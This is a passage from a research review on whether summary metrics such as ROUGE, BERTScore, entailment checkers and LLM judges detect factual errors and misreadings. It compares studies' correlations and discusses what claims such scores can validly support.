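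The scores also seem to agree better with human judgement when summaries contain little **paraphrase**. Nguyen and colleagues compared ROUGE with people's judgements of factual consistency in two collections of news summaries, each from a single pre-LLM system. One system, Bottom-Up, was designed to copy selected phrases from the article. On its 235 summaries, ROUGE's tau was between 0.23 and 0.32. The other, BART, had learned to write one-sentence summaries in the BBC's style, which mostly paraphrased the article. On its 239 summaries, tau was between −0.08 and 0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

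The BBC result also shows that the type of error can't fully explain when the scores agree with human judgement. Most errors in summaries of this kind are added content, which is easy to detect by measuring overlap with the source only if the rest of the summary keeps to the source's words. When a summary paraphrases heavily, its correct words are missing from the article too, and the metric can't distinguish them from the invented ones.

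The scores seem to agree with human judgement best about missing content. BERTScore agreed best with the medical experts on relevance and completeness, and ROUGE had its strongest correlation with omissions in the meeting summaries. Neither 2025 study found comparable agreement about distorted facts.

The scores agree with human judgement more when systems have **wide differences in quality**, and this condition has been tested most directly. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) used two collections of news summaries, from 16 and 25 pre-LLM systems, that people had rated for content. Across all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1's rank correlation (tau) with the human ranking was 0.45 in one collection and 0.73 in the other. Among pairs whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by less than half a point (the average improvement that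 papers on this dataset report for a new system), tau fell to 0.08 and 0.

In the smaller collection, about 24 of the 120 pairs were that close, so a tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE ordered about 13 of them as people did and 11 the other way. BERTScore did better on these pairs, but its tau still fell from 0.77 to 0.42. Both estimates are imprecise because there are so few pairs, and the human rankings were themselves unstable. Deutsch and colleagues note that a system that scores five to ten ROUGE points higher is usually better, so steady gains over several years probably reflect real progress.

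The models in the medical study differed widely. Experts gave the weakest an average of 2.4 for relevance and the two strongest 3.8. Larger models are often much closer together. In *References Matter*, three students rated summaries by Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and two small open models on 48 documents of 12 kinds, such as interviews and travel guides. Average consistency with the source ranged only from 4.14 to 4.61 out of 5, and the correlations between metrics and ratings were weak or absent. The survey *Summarizing Speech* (2025) likewise reports that overlap metrics fail to separate similar or high-scoring summaries.

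### What ROUGE was built for

Many of ROUGE's poor results arguably come from using it for something it was never meant to do. Lin introduced the scores in *ROUGE* (2004) as a substitute for human grading at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), an annual evaluation campaign where even a simple manual evaluation would have taken over 3,000 hours. DUC assessors estimated how much of a human summary's content each system's summary covered. Lin averaged the ROUGE scores and the coverage scores for each system, then correlated the averages.

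For 100-word summaries of single documents, ROUGE-2's Pearson correlation with human coverage scores was 0.84 across 12 systems in 2001 and 0.99 across 14 systems in 2002. Using three references instead of one raised the 2001 figure to 0.87. Correlations were generally lower for summaries of several documents. At the same length and with one reference, ROUGE-1 reached 0.48 to 0.66, or 0.71 to 0.86 when common words such as "the" were left out.

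Lin's *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (2004) tested how many documents ROUGE needs to compare systems reliably. With one document, ROUGE-1's correlation with human coverage scores was 0.02. It rose to 0.60 with 31 documents and 0.83 with 136. After allowing for sampling error, Lin estimated that a reliable comparison needed 86 documents with one reference each, or 71 with three. Lin adds that diagnosing errors in individual summaries would require several references.

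The defence is sound but limited. ROUGE worked well for comparing how much content different systems selected, on average over many documents. Low correlations on individual summaries don't contradict that, because Lin never claimed that ROUGE would work on one summary with one reference.

Current uses of the metrics meet only some of these conditions. Large benchmarks have enough documents. The news dataset that Deutsch and colleagues used has 11,490 test articles, and when the metrics are computed on all of them, their rankings of systems barely change from one random sample to another. Small studies, such as those with 30 patents or 50 hospital notes, fall below Lin's threshold.

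Most datasets provide only one reference summary per document. *References Matter* tested how much the choice of reference affects system rankings by picking a reference at random for each document, ranking the systems, and repeating this 100 times. The ROUGE rankings correlated only very weakly to moderately with each other, and some pairs correlated negatively. Metrics that compare meaning gave more stable rankings. Metrics also tended to agree better with human judgement when they used more references. A ranking that is stable over thousands of articles can therefore still depend on who wrote the references.

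Researchers also use ROUGE to compare systems that are too similar for it to distinguish reliably, and to support claims about overall quality. The second use was already doubtful on DUC's own data. *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (2016) cites an analysis of the 2005 to 2007 campaigns in which some systems had high ROUGE scores but not correspondingly good ratings for language or for how well they answered the request.

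Even where all of Lin's conditions hold, the original results are weak evidence that ROUGE detects misreading, because the assessors measured how much of a human summary each system covered. A system could add a false statement without losing any coverage, and ROUGE didn't penalise it either, since at DUC it counted only recall.

Lin was aware that summaries can reverse roles. In one example, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". ROUGE-2 gives both candidates the same score because each shares only the bigram "the gunman" with the reference, while ROUGE-L scores them 0.75 and 0.50. Lin concludes that ROUGE-L can work reliably on single sentences. But the two candidates use the same words, so the example doesn't test whether a reversed sentence would score below a correct paraphrase in different words. In the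 laundry example, the reversed sentence scored far above the paraphrase.

### Agreement without detection

Pooling summaries from several models can make a metric seem to respond to errors when it is responding to other differences between the models, as may have happened in the fiction study. Models can differ greatly in both errors and relevance. In the medical study, experts found a hallucination in 12 of the 30 summaries by Llama 3.2 3B and in three of the 30 by Llama 3.3 70B. The average relevance grades were 2.4 for the 3B model and 3.8 for the 70B model.

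Now imagine a metric that measures only relevance. It scores every summary by the larger model above every summary by the smaller one, and hallucinations have no effect on its scores. Suppose we pick one of the 15 summaries with a hallucination and one of the 45 without:

- In 48% of cases, the faulty summary comes from the smaller model and the sound one from the larger, so the faulty one scores lower.
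- In 44% of cases, both come from the same model, and the faulty one scores lower half the time.
- In the remaining 8%, the faulty summary comes from the larger model and scores higher.

The faulty summary therefore scores lower 70% of the time. That is better than BERTScore's 64% in the actual study, even though the imaginary metric cannot detect hallucinations. BERTScore's correlation of 0.23 could have arisen in the same way, because the study pooled all six models. Separate correlations for each model would help rule this out, but the paper doesn't report them.

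The same reasoning applies to summaries from a single model. Difficult documents tend to produce summaries that are both less complete and less accurate, so a metric that is sensitive to missing content will be lower, on average, where there are more errors. Low scores may therefore help in deciding which summaries to check first, but they don't help find a single misreading in an otherwise good summary. One model in the medical study gave a patient's temperature as 39.0 °C when the recorded value was 36.6 °C. A radiologist would read that as a fever, but if the rest of the summary closely followed the physician's, its BERTScore would be among the highest in the study.

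## Do source-based checkers and LLM judges detect more?

Writing a temperature of 39.0 °C instead of 36.6 °C hardly changes a summary's similarity to one written by a physician, but a program that compares the summary with the patient's record might find the error. Researchers use entailment models, question-answering checks and LLM judges to make this comparison. The case against ROUGE and BERTScore depends partly on how much better these methods do.

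### Checking one sentence in three ways

The reversed sentence from the laundry example, "Brian will ask Boris to bring home the clothes", shows how each method works. In the chat, Boris will ask Brian.

An entailment model estimates how likely it is that a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. SummaC, a widely used checker, pairs every source sentence *d*ᵢ with every summary sentence *s*ⱼ and computes *e*, the probability that the first implies the second. It keeps the highest value for each of the *m* summary sentences and averages them:

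$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i\, e(d_i, s_j)$$

Nothing in the chat implies that Boris will get the clothes, so the reversed sentence should score low. But the correct sentence may score low too, because Boris's reply doesn't mention clothes and Maya's request doesn't mention Brian. Sung and colleagues therefore compare each statement with five lines of conversation at a time.

A question-answering check, such as QAFactEval, generates questions from the summary. From the reversed sentence, one model might generate "Who will bring home the clothes?", with "Boris" as the expected answer. A second model answers the question from the chat. If it answers "Brian", the mismatch lowers the score.

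An LLM judge receives a prompt containing the source, the summary and grading instructions. G-Eval returns one rating for the whole summary. FineSurE has the LLM assign each sentence to one of nine categories (seven types of error, "other error" and "no error"). Its faithfulness score is the share of sentences without an error. The reversed sentence should count as an entity error, which would give this one-sentence summary a score of zero.

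Some methods first split the summary into smaller claims. The reversed sentence might become "Somebody will ask somebody else to bring home the clothes", "Brian will do the asking" and "Boris will be the one asked". The chat supports only the first claim, so the score is one third. The score depends on how well the LLM splits the sentence. If it produced only "Somebody will bring home the clothes" and "Boris and Brian will talk about it", the chat would support both claims and the method would miss the error.

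### Older news summaries

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods with overlap scores on FRANK's pre-LLM news summaries. The table shows the correlations with human judgements of faithfulness.

| Method | Individual summaries (Pearson) | Whole systems (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| BERTScore | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| SummaC (entailment) | 0.83 | 0.88 |
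| QAFactEval (questions) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 (judge) | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| FineSurE with GPT-4 (judge) | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The source-based methods do much better on individual summaries, but ROUGE-2 ranks whole systems as well as either judge does. Song and colleagues write that FineSurE significantly outperforms the entailment and question-answering methods, but the correlations on individual summaries don't support this.

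The gap on individual summaries is also less impressive than it looks, because these figures pool the BBC summaries, 92% of which had an error, with the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, 43% of which did. Suppose both collections are the same size, each BBC summary is one sentence, and half the sentences are wrong in a faulty CNN or Daily Mail summary. A program that gave every BBC summary 0 and every other summary 1 would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the share of correct sentences. So a correlation of 0.83 doesn't show how well a checker finds the faulty summaries within one collection. Pooling also raises ROUGE-1's correlation, yet it was only 0.14 in Pagnoni and colleagues' corrected figures.

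FineSurE's balanced accuracy on single sentences was 86.4%, rising to about 92% with GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B as the judge. Song and colleagues don't report balanced accuracy for the other methods, so these figures don't show that FineSurE beats them. Pooling the BBC summaries with those from CNN and the Daily Mail also matters here, but less. If the CNN and Daily Mail summaries have three sentences each, flagging every BBC sentence and nothing else would give a balanced accuracy of a little over 75%.

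Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences are wrong, and the judge is right on 86.4% of both the wrong and the correct sentences. It would flag about 43 wrong sentences and 129 correct ones, so about three out of four flagged sentences would be fine.

Naming the type of error was harder. Given seven types, GPT-4-turbo chose the right one 42% of the time on average and GPT-4o 53%, compared with 14% for guessing. GPT-4-turbo did best on entity errors (64%) and worst on wrong links between statements (19%), such as a reversed order of events. However, the FRANK data had only a few dozen of these linking errors.

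Overlap scores do better on omissions. On another collection of 2,500 news summaries, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.48 with people's judgements of coverage, compared with 0.31 for G-Eval. But G-Eval has no coverage score, so Song and colleagues used its coherence rating instead, which makes the comparison unfair. FineSurE's correlation was 0.69 when people listed the article's key facts and 0.57 when GPT-4 did.

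*Can We Trust the Judges?* cites a broader comparison, on 11 annotated datasets, in which source-based methods that use entailment or question answering also did much better than BERTScore and n-gram overlap. The comparison used a yes-or-no label for each example rather than averages for whole systems.

### Summaries written by LLMs

The advantage of the older checkers mostly disappears on LLM summaries. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had nine models summarise 25 texts from each of nine domains. Seven of the models were LLMs, including GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1. Three people judged every sentence, and the table gives the Pearson correlation between each metric's score and the share of sentences they judged correct. MiniCheck is a small model trained on artificial errors to verify statements. The last column is a version of G-Eval that grades each sentence separately.

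| Domain | SummaC | QAFactEval | MiniCheck | G-Eval | G-Eval by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Everyday conversations | −0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Meetings | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Government reports | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Medical papers | −0.13 | 0.19 | 0.13 | −0.14 | 0.55 |
| Science fiction | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

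SummaC's correlation on news was 0.07, compared with 0.83 on FRANK. Lee and colleagues conclude that checkers not based on LLMs do poorly on errors that LLMs make, but the texts were also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those for which an LLM had found an error in at least one of the nine summaries. FActScore, which splits summaries into claims, also did poorly, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.10. Lee and colleagues blame the splitting, which often produced overlapping or false claims.

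The human labels may favour the judges. Annotators saw an LLM's verdict and reasoning for each sentence, which raised their agreement from 0.28 to 0.63. They rejected 19% of the errors it flagged, so they didn't simply copy it. But they found errors in only 2.6% of the sentences it passed, and errors the LLM missed were probably easy for them to miss too.

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) separated older models' summaries from those of LLMs in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*. They had linguists mark errors in GPT-4's and Alpaca-13B's summaries of everyday conversations, and compared how well automatic methods found these errors and those of smaller, older models. The figures are balanced accuracies, so guessing would give 50%.

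| Method | Older models' summaries | LLM summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 51.2% | 46.9% |
| QAFactEval | 45.0% | 39.8% |
| ChatGPT, one verdict per summary | 72.1% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT, a separate prompt for each type of error | 75.6% | 70.3% |

ChatGPT did worse on the LLM summaries with both prompts. Some of the errors it missed are debatable. In one chat, Greg and Betsy argue about who will pick up Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". The chat never says so, but most readers would assume it. Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors in LLM summaries and 1% of those in BART summaries.

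The figures below 50% for SummaC and QAFactEval may partly come from a mistake. The paper says that scores above a cutoff counted as unfaithful, but these checkers give higher scores to more faithful summaries. If the researchers did apply the cutoff this way, QAFactEval's 39.8% should be 60.2%. Such comparisons also call for caution more generally because, according to *Mycelium* (2026), the meaning of a detector's score depends on how the benchmark defines and constructs hallucinations.

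Entailment scores also did poorly on summaries from newer models. Williams (2026, *Faithful by Design*) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. One annotator rated 51 of the 1,800 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness. The best of three entailment-based scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with the overall rating (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53). For claims that go beyond the trial's data, the most common problem, the correlation was −0.06.

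Williams explains that a plausible added claim can get a normal score because it doesn't contradict the record. But an entailment model is supposed to distinguish "does not contradict" from "implies". The model probably struggled with trial records in general, since the average probability of entailment was only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on the summariser. If nearly every sentence scores low, the score can't separate sound claims from invented ones. Adding medical abstracts to the models' prompts raised the average by 0.0125. Williams calls these summaries more faithful, but we can't tell from the score whether they contained fewer unsupported claims.

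### Long sources and reworded summaries

Most checkers can't take in a long document at once, so some search the source for the passages most similar to each summary sentence, score the sentence against each passage and keep the highest score. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* tested six checkers this way on science fiction stories, court judgments and sets of research papers. Average source lengths ranged from 5,200 to 16,341 tokens.

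The researchers had GPT-4o edit the summaries without changing their meaning, for example by replacing words with synonyms or rephrasing a statement as an equivalent negation. A good checker should give both versions nearly the same score. The scores from all six checkers changed to some extent. UniEval, which answers yes-or-no questions about a summary, gave lower scores to the equivalent negations in every domain. MiniCheck was the most stable, but it also had trouble with negations in the legal summaries. GPT-4o may have accidentally changed the meaning of some summaries, in which case a changed score would be correct.

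Scores also depended on how much text surrounded each passage. With two extra sentences on either side, AlignScore's average for the same court summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64, while SummaC's barely changed. The study has no human labels, so it's unclear which score is more accurate. Scores were less reliable for sentences that condense information from many parts of a document. This is a serious limitation for detecting comprehension failures, because a summary of a character's motive or a court's reasoning must often combine distant passages.

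*Can We Trust the Judges?* tested cases where the meaning does change, using correct answers to factual questions and four increasingly wrong versions of each. In one example, the date of the US Declaration of Independence changes from July 1776 to August 1776, then to 1781, and the most corrupted version says the colonies were escaping Spanish rule. A method that splits answers into claims and compares them with the correct answer tracked the growing number of errors better than LLM judges that gave a direct verdict.

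A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with FActScore's poor results in *UniSumEval*. In the perturbation test, the method had a short correct answer for comparison, and each version contained more wrong details than the last. A meeting summary has no such answer to compare against, and its only error may be one wrong relation between two people. The paper also cites a test in which LLM judges missed, on average, more than half of the deliberately introduced drops in quality.

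### When the judge and the writer make the same mistake

An LLM judge can misread the source, a weakness that ROUGE and BERTScore don't have because they don't use the source. ChatGPT, for example, wrongly answered "Boris" to the laundry question. If ChatGPT also did the checking, that answer would match the reversed summary, and the error would go undetected.

How often this happens is hard to measure. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) reports a systematic bias in how LLMs assess their own summaries, and in the fiction study GPT-4 rated its own summaries more favorably than the writers did. Using a different model as the judge helps if the two models make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may make some of the same ones.

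A judge's mistakes can also come from how it turns its assessment into a rating. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate 1,600 news summaries and recorded the models' internal activations just before each rating. They then trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict experts' ratings from those activations. The table shows agreement with the experts on 320 other summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

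| Criterion | Gemma 3 rating | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5 rating | Qwen 3.5 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | – |
| Consistency with the source | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

On consistency, the criterion closest to comprehension, the probe beat Qwen's own rating but did worse than Gemma's. The probes had an advantage over the ratings because they had learned from the experts' ratings of other summaries of the same articles by the same systems, so some of the improvement may come from recognising a system or an article. The result suggests that better ways of reading out a judge's assessment could help, but it does not suggest that the activations contain a reliable signal for every misreading.

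### Misread conversations

The closest tests of comprehension failure use conversations, where swapped speakers and changed meanings are common. Sung and colleagues tested their checker's entailment step on statements about telephone calls. Given only the relevant passage, the model accepted 88.4% of the supported statements and rejected 63.6% of the unsupported ones. When it had to search the whole call, it accepted 92.2% of the supported statements but rejected only 39.7% of the unsupported ones.

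This is probably because the method keeps the highest score from any part of the call, so a false statement is more likely to match something in a longer call. A stricter cutoff raised the share of unsupported statements rejected to 61.4% but lowered the share of supported ones accepted to 85.0%. Sung and colleagues kept the looser cutoff because they considered it more important to recognise supported statements. Their checker gives GPT-4o's summaries high faithfulness scores, but it may therefore miss some errors in them.

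Most of the wrongly accepted statements had swapped speakers or changed tenses. In one call, speaker A says of someone else, "He plays on *Murphy Brown*", a television series, and the model accepted the statement that A plays on it. This is the same type of error as the reversed laundry summary. The labels aren't perfect, since all annotators agreed on only half the statements.

Ramnath and colleagues tested newer judges on the 192 Llama 3.3 summaries described earlier, using a separate prompt for each error type. The figures are balanced accuracies on whole summaries.

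| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the wrong order | 78.4% | 73.4% |
| Remark credited to the wrong speaker | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Wrong things linked together | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% |

Both judges performed close to chance at detecting changed meaning, the category that includes misread idioms and ambiguous phrases. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the LLMs tolerate changes in meaning more than the human annotators did, and they describe their labels as moderately harsh. The category also includes exaggeration and questions the summary presents as statements, so some of the disagreement may be about wording. Better prompts might have helped. The researchers did not check whether the judges gave sound reasons for their verdicts.

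Other tests found similar difficulties with relations and implied information. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) found that models detected hallucinations less well in dialogue summaries than in answers to questions, partly because wrong relations were hard to isolate from the surrounding text. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) found that the most common explanation for missed errors was missing or implicit information, which accounted for 73 of 163 cases.

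None of these studies checked whether the summariser had misread its source, for instance by asking it questions as She and colleagues did. Ramnath and colleagues also didn't compute ROUGE or BERTScore for their summaries, so the best available comparison is with the older meeting summaries that Kirstein and colleagues annotated. Under the conversion used for those summaries, and assuming the best possible cutoff, a balanced accuracy of 71% on wrong speakers means that a faulty summary would score below a sound one in about 78% of pairs. The figure for ROUGE-1 on wrong references in the meeting summaries was about 56%. For changed meaning, GPT-5's balanced accuracy of 55% corresponds to about 57% of pairs, while ROUGE-1 reached 63% for incorrect reasoning in the meeting summaries. The meeting study had very few faulty summaries and the categories don't match exactly, but the figures suggest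 that a judge is better than ROUGE-1 at catching a swapped speaker and perhaps no better at catching a misunderstood remark.

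## What can a ROUGE or BERTScore result validly support?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality its users take it to measure. ROUGE-1 may be a valid measure of shared vocabulary but an invalid measure of comprehension, so its validity can only be judged for a particular claim. Researchers usually check whether a score covers the quality, agrees with other measures of it, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as a summary's style or length.

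### Coverage, agreement and irrelevant differences

ROUGE and BERTScore results can't support claims about whether a model misread the source, because the metrics usually compare the summary with a reference and leave the source out. They support claims about content selection better, since recall rewards a summary for including what the reference includes.

Nobody can check coverage, though, until the user of a score says what the score is for. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) reviewed 110 papers from 2023 and recorded why each metric was chosen. In 77% of cases the authors gave no reason, and in another 10% they said they were following earlier work.

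A score's agreement with other measures can depend on which version of the score is used. The table compares the students' ratings in *References Matter* of how consistent four LLMs' summaries are with the source with the overlap scores for the same documents.

| Model | Students' rating | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.61 | 47.0 | 19.1 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.48 | 45.0 | 18.7 | 90.4 |
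| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.33 | 44.0 | 19.2 | 90.2 |
| Llama 3 | 4.14 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 90.3 |

ROUGE-1 ranks the four models in the same order as the students do. ROUGE-2 agrees with the students on only one of the six pairs, and BERTScore on two. The students' ratings of neighbouring models are too close to separate with 48 documents, but GPT-4o is clearly ahead of Llama 3, and both ROUGE-2 and BERTScore rank Llama 3 higher. ROUGE-1's match may be luck, since a random ordering of four models would be right one time in 24.

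Length should not matter to a measure of accuracy, but it affects ROUGE in a way that we can work out from the formula for ROUGE-1's F1, 2*m*/(|*S*| + |*R*|), with *m* matching words in a summary of length |*S*| and a reference of length |*R*|. Suppose a model adds *k* words, and a share *q* of them match reference words that the summary had not yet matched. The score rises if

$$\frac{2(m+qk)}{|S|+|R|+k} > \frac{2m}{|S|+|R|}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q > \frac{m}{|S|+|R|} = \frac{F1}{2}$$

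A 30-word summary that shares 16 words with a 50-word reference has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.40. Adding a 20-word sentence raises the score if more than four of its words match. With five matches, F1 becomes 0.42, even if the other 15 words are padding or wrong.

Researchers disagree about how summary length affects overlap scores. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that longer outputs tend to score better, and Gehrmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which ROUGE rose with length up to a point, even when the longer summaries were worse. Cachola and colleagues saw scores fall as summaries grew, but they started from the reference summaries, which already contained every reference word, so added text had nothing new to match.

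Style has a similar effect. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small versions of Qwen 2.5 to summarise more faithfully. They report ROUGE and BERTScore, but find them "wanting" for modern LLMs and add GPT-4o as a judge. The last column of the table is the share of a summary's statements that GPT-4o found faithful.

| Qwen 2.5 model | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Faithful statements |
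|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, original | 0.40 | 0.64 | 72% |
| 0.5B, trained on reference summaries | 0.44 | 0.66 | 73% |
| 0.5B, preference training | 0.44 | 0.66 | 77% |
| 3B, original | 0.47 | 0.68 | 91% |
| 7B, original | 0.47 | 0.68 | 95% |

Training on reference summaries raised ROUGE-1 by four points and faithfulness by one. Preference training, which taught the model to favour correct summaries over versions with planted errors, gave the same ROUGE-1 and BERTScore but more faithful statements. The original 3B and 7B models have identical scores, but the 7B model makes about half as many unfaithful statements. GPT-4o's judgments are imperfect and the gaps between the 0.5B models are small, so the individual figures are approximate. Across the whole range of models, the scores still rise with faithfulness, because larger models are better at most things.

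### Stable scores and valid scores

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. A metric that gave every summary 0.9 would be perfectly reliable but would not measure anything about the summaries.

In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) call BERTScore the most "stable and trustworthy" metric, but their evidence concerns only reliability. They had three small models, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, summarise a total of 96 news articles, medical papers and court judgments 100 times each with an unchanged prompt. They scored every summary against the reference with BERTScore and against the source document with AlignScore.

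A document's stability coefficient is 1 minus the gap between its highest and lowest scores. A collection's stability coefficient is the lowest coefficient of any document in it. On news, BERTScore's coefficients were between 0.65 and 0.80, depending on the model, and AlignScore's were at most 0.01.

The coefficient favours metrics whose scores fall in a narrow part of their scale, as BERTScore's do. It also penalises metrics that detect real differences. If only some of the 100 summaries contain errors, the scores from a valid measure of accuracy have to vary. For one news article, Gemma's summaries averaged 0.48 on AlignScore and Llama's 0.12, while their BERTScores averaged 0.645 and 0.633. Either Llama's summaries were much less faithful and BERTScore barely reflected it, or AlignScore was wrong. Nobody read the summaries to find out, and Bhatnagar and colleagues list the lack of expert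 or user evaluation among their study's limitations.

Their data are more useful as a warning against judging a model by a single summary. The BERTScores of 100 Llama summaries of one news article ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, so a researcher who generates only one summary could get almost any score in that range. Averaging over many articles reduces this variation. On another article, Llama's scores had a standard deviation of 0.035. If that is typical, a model's average over 48 articles has a standard deviation of about 0.035/√48 = 0.005 between runs, and the difference between two such models has one of about 0.007. Over the 11,490 articles of the CNN/Daily Mail test set, the standard deviation of the difference falls below 0.001.

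A metric's system rankings can be stable on one dataset and unstable on another. When *References Matter* varied the reference, BERTScore's rankings of 20 systems on news had an average tau of 0.79 with each other. On the collection with 12 kinds of text and four LLMs, the average was 0.17, against 0.53 for ROUGE-1. The second result is rough because four systems make only six pairs, but the results don't support calling BERTScore stable in general.

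Choosing the metric with the most consistent scores can mean choosing a less valid one. *AllSummedUp* (2025) compared six metrics, from ROUGE to LLM judges, on a collection of human-rated news summaries. The metrics that agreed best with the human ratings tended to be slower and to vary more from run to run.

### Four claims, from best to worst supported

| Claim | Support from a score alone | Further evidence needed |
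|---|---|---|
| This output resembles the reference | Strong | The software, its settings and, for BERTScore, the underlying model |
| This model selects similar content | Fair, for averages over many documents and clear gaps | Summaries of similar length, several references, and a human check of coverage on a sample |
| This model is more accurate | Weak | Error annotation, or a source-based checker that people have tested on similar summaries |
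| This model understood the text | Almost none | Annotated misreadings, direct questions about the misread points, and sources the model can't know from training |

Even the safest claim depends on details that papers often omit. Of the 2023 papers using ROUGE that Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues surveyed, 63% gave no implementation details. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, the most popular Python version of ROUGE uses a different list of common words from the original program, and software built around the original can shift scores by more than half a point. That is as large as the average improvement that papers on CNN/Daily Mail report for a new system.

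A summary that resembles the reference also doesn't necessarily resemble human summaries in general. *References Matter* scored the original CNN/Daily Mail references against ten newly written human summaries of each article. On the word-matching metrics, the original references scored lower than every model's summaries, with one exception.

For content selection, the results of the radiology study *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* support automatic metrics more strongly than its conclusion suggests. The study calls these metrics poorly applicable to its task, partly because short summaries inevitably score low against long patient records, but low scores can still rank models correctly. BERTScore ranked the six models in the same order as the experts' relevance ratings, apart from a tie for first place, and ROUGE-1 swapped only one pair.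 The models differed widely in quality, though, which makes ranking easier.

ROUGE-1 also ordered 13 of the 15 pairs of models as the experts' hallucination ratings did, but this doesn't establish the third claim, because the agreement probably reflects a general difference in quality between the models. When the more accurate summary resembles the reference less, as happened with the news, medical and handoff summaries with reversed rankings, it gets the lower score. The score can also miss a difference in accuracy altogether, as it did for the two Qwen models.

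A claim about understanding needs more than error annotation, since a wrong summary can come from careless writing and a correct one from memory.

### The dispute over practice

El Filali and Bedar recommend that teams begin with manual error analysis, in which people read outputs and sort the failures into types. They call scores such as ROUGE and BERTScore "often counterproductive" because these reward resemblance to a reference and so favour fluent but wrong answers. They base this on examples and practitioners' experience, not an experiment, but their claim that the scores favour wrong answers is consistent with the evidence from annotated summaries.

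The main argument for keeping the scores is that they save time and money. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) describes reference-based scoring as faster and cheaper than human evaluation, but warns that its reliability depends heavily on the references. In the BBC collection, for instance, 54% of references lack key information. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a careful protocol for finding errors in 300-word computer-written texts that took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 per text, which is too slow and expensive to repeat after every change to a model.

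Developers use automatic scores for regression checks, which test whether a new version has become worse than the old one. El Filali and Bedar accept this use of benchmarks in general, writing that the absolute score matters little as long as a sudden drop shows that something broke. They don't extend the argument to ROUGE, but it could apply. If a model starts producing empty or off-topic summaries, they will usually overlap less with the reference summaries, but the overlap may not fall if the model starts swapping speakers. A harmless change of style can also cause a false alarm.

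The direct evidence for this use comes mainly from translation. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a review that found BLEU useful for diagnosing problems while developing translation systems, but not for other tasks. They also argue that current methods are suited to choosing the best model, but not to describing how good it is.

Comparison with older results is another reason to keep the scores. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of the field, reports that by 2010 researchers expected every summarisation paper to use ROUGE, and human evaluation had become unusual at the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). A new paper that leaves ROUGE out is hard to compare with two decades of published results. But the comparison is less reliable when the ROUGE settings differ, and many papers don't report theirs.

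Surveys give some idea of how often researchers rely on the scores alone:

- Every paper that introduced a new summarisation model at the ACL's 2021 conferences used ROUGE, and 69% used nothing else, according to Gehrmann and colleagues.
- In the 2023 survey of text generation papers, 98 papers used automatic metrics and only 53 combined them with human evaluation. The other 45 relied on automatic metrics of some kind, not necessarily ROUGE.
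- Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024. Ten used only automatic metrics, six analysed the models' failures, and one analysed risks to patients.

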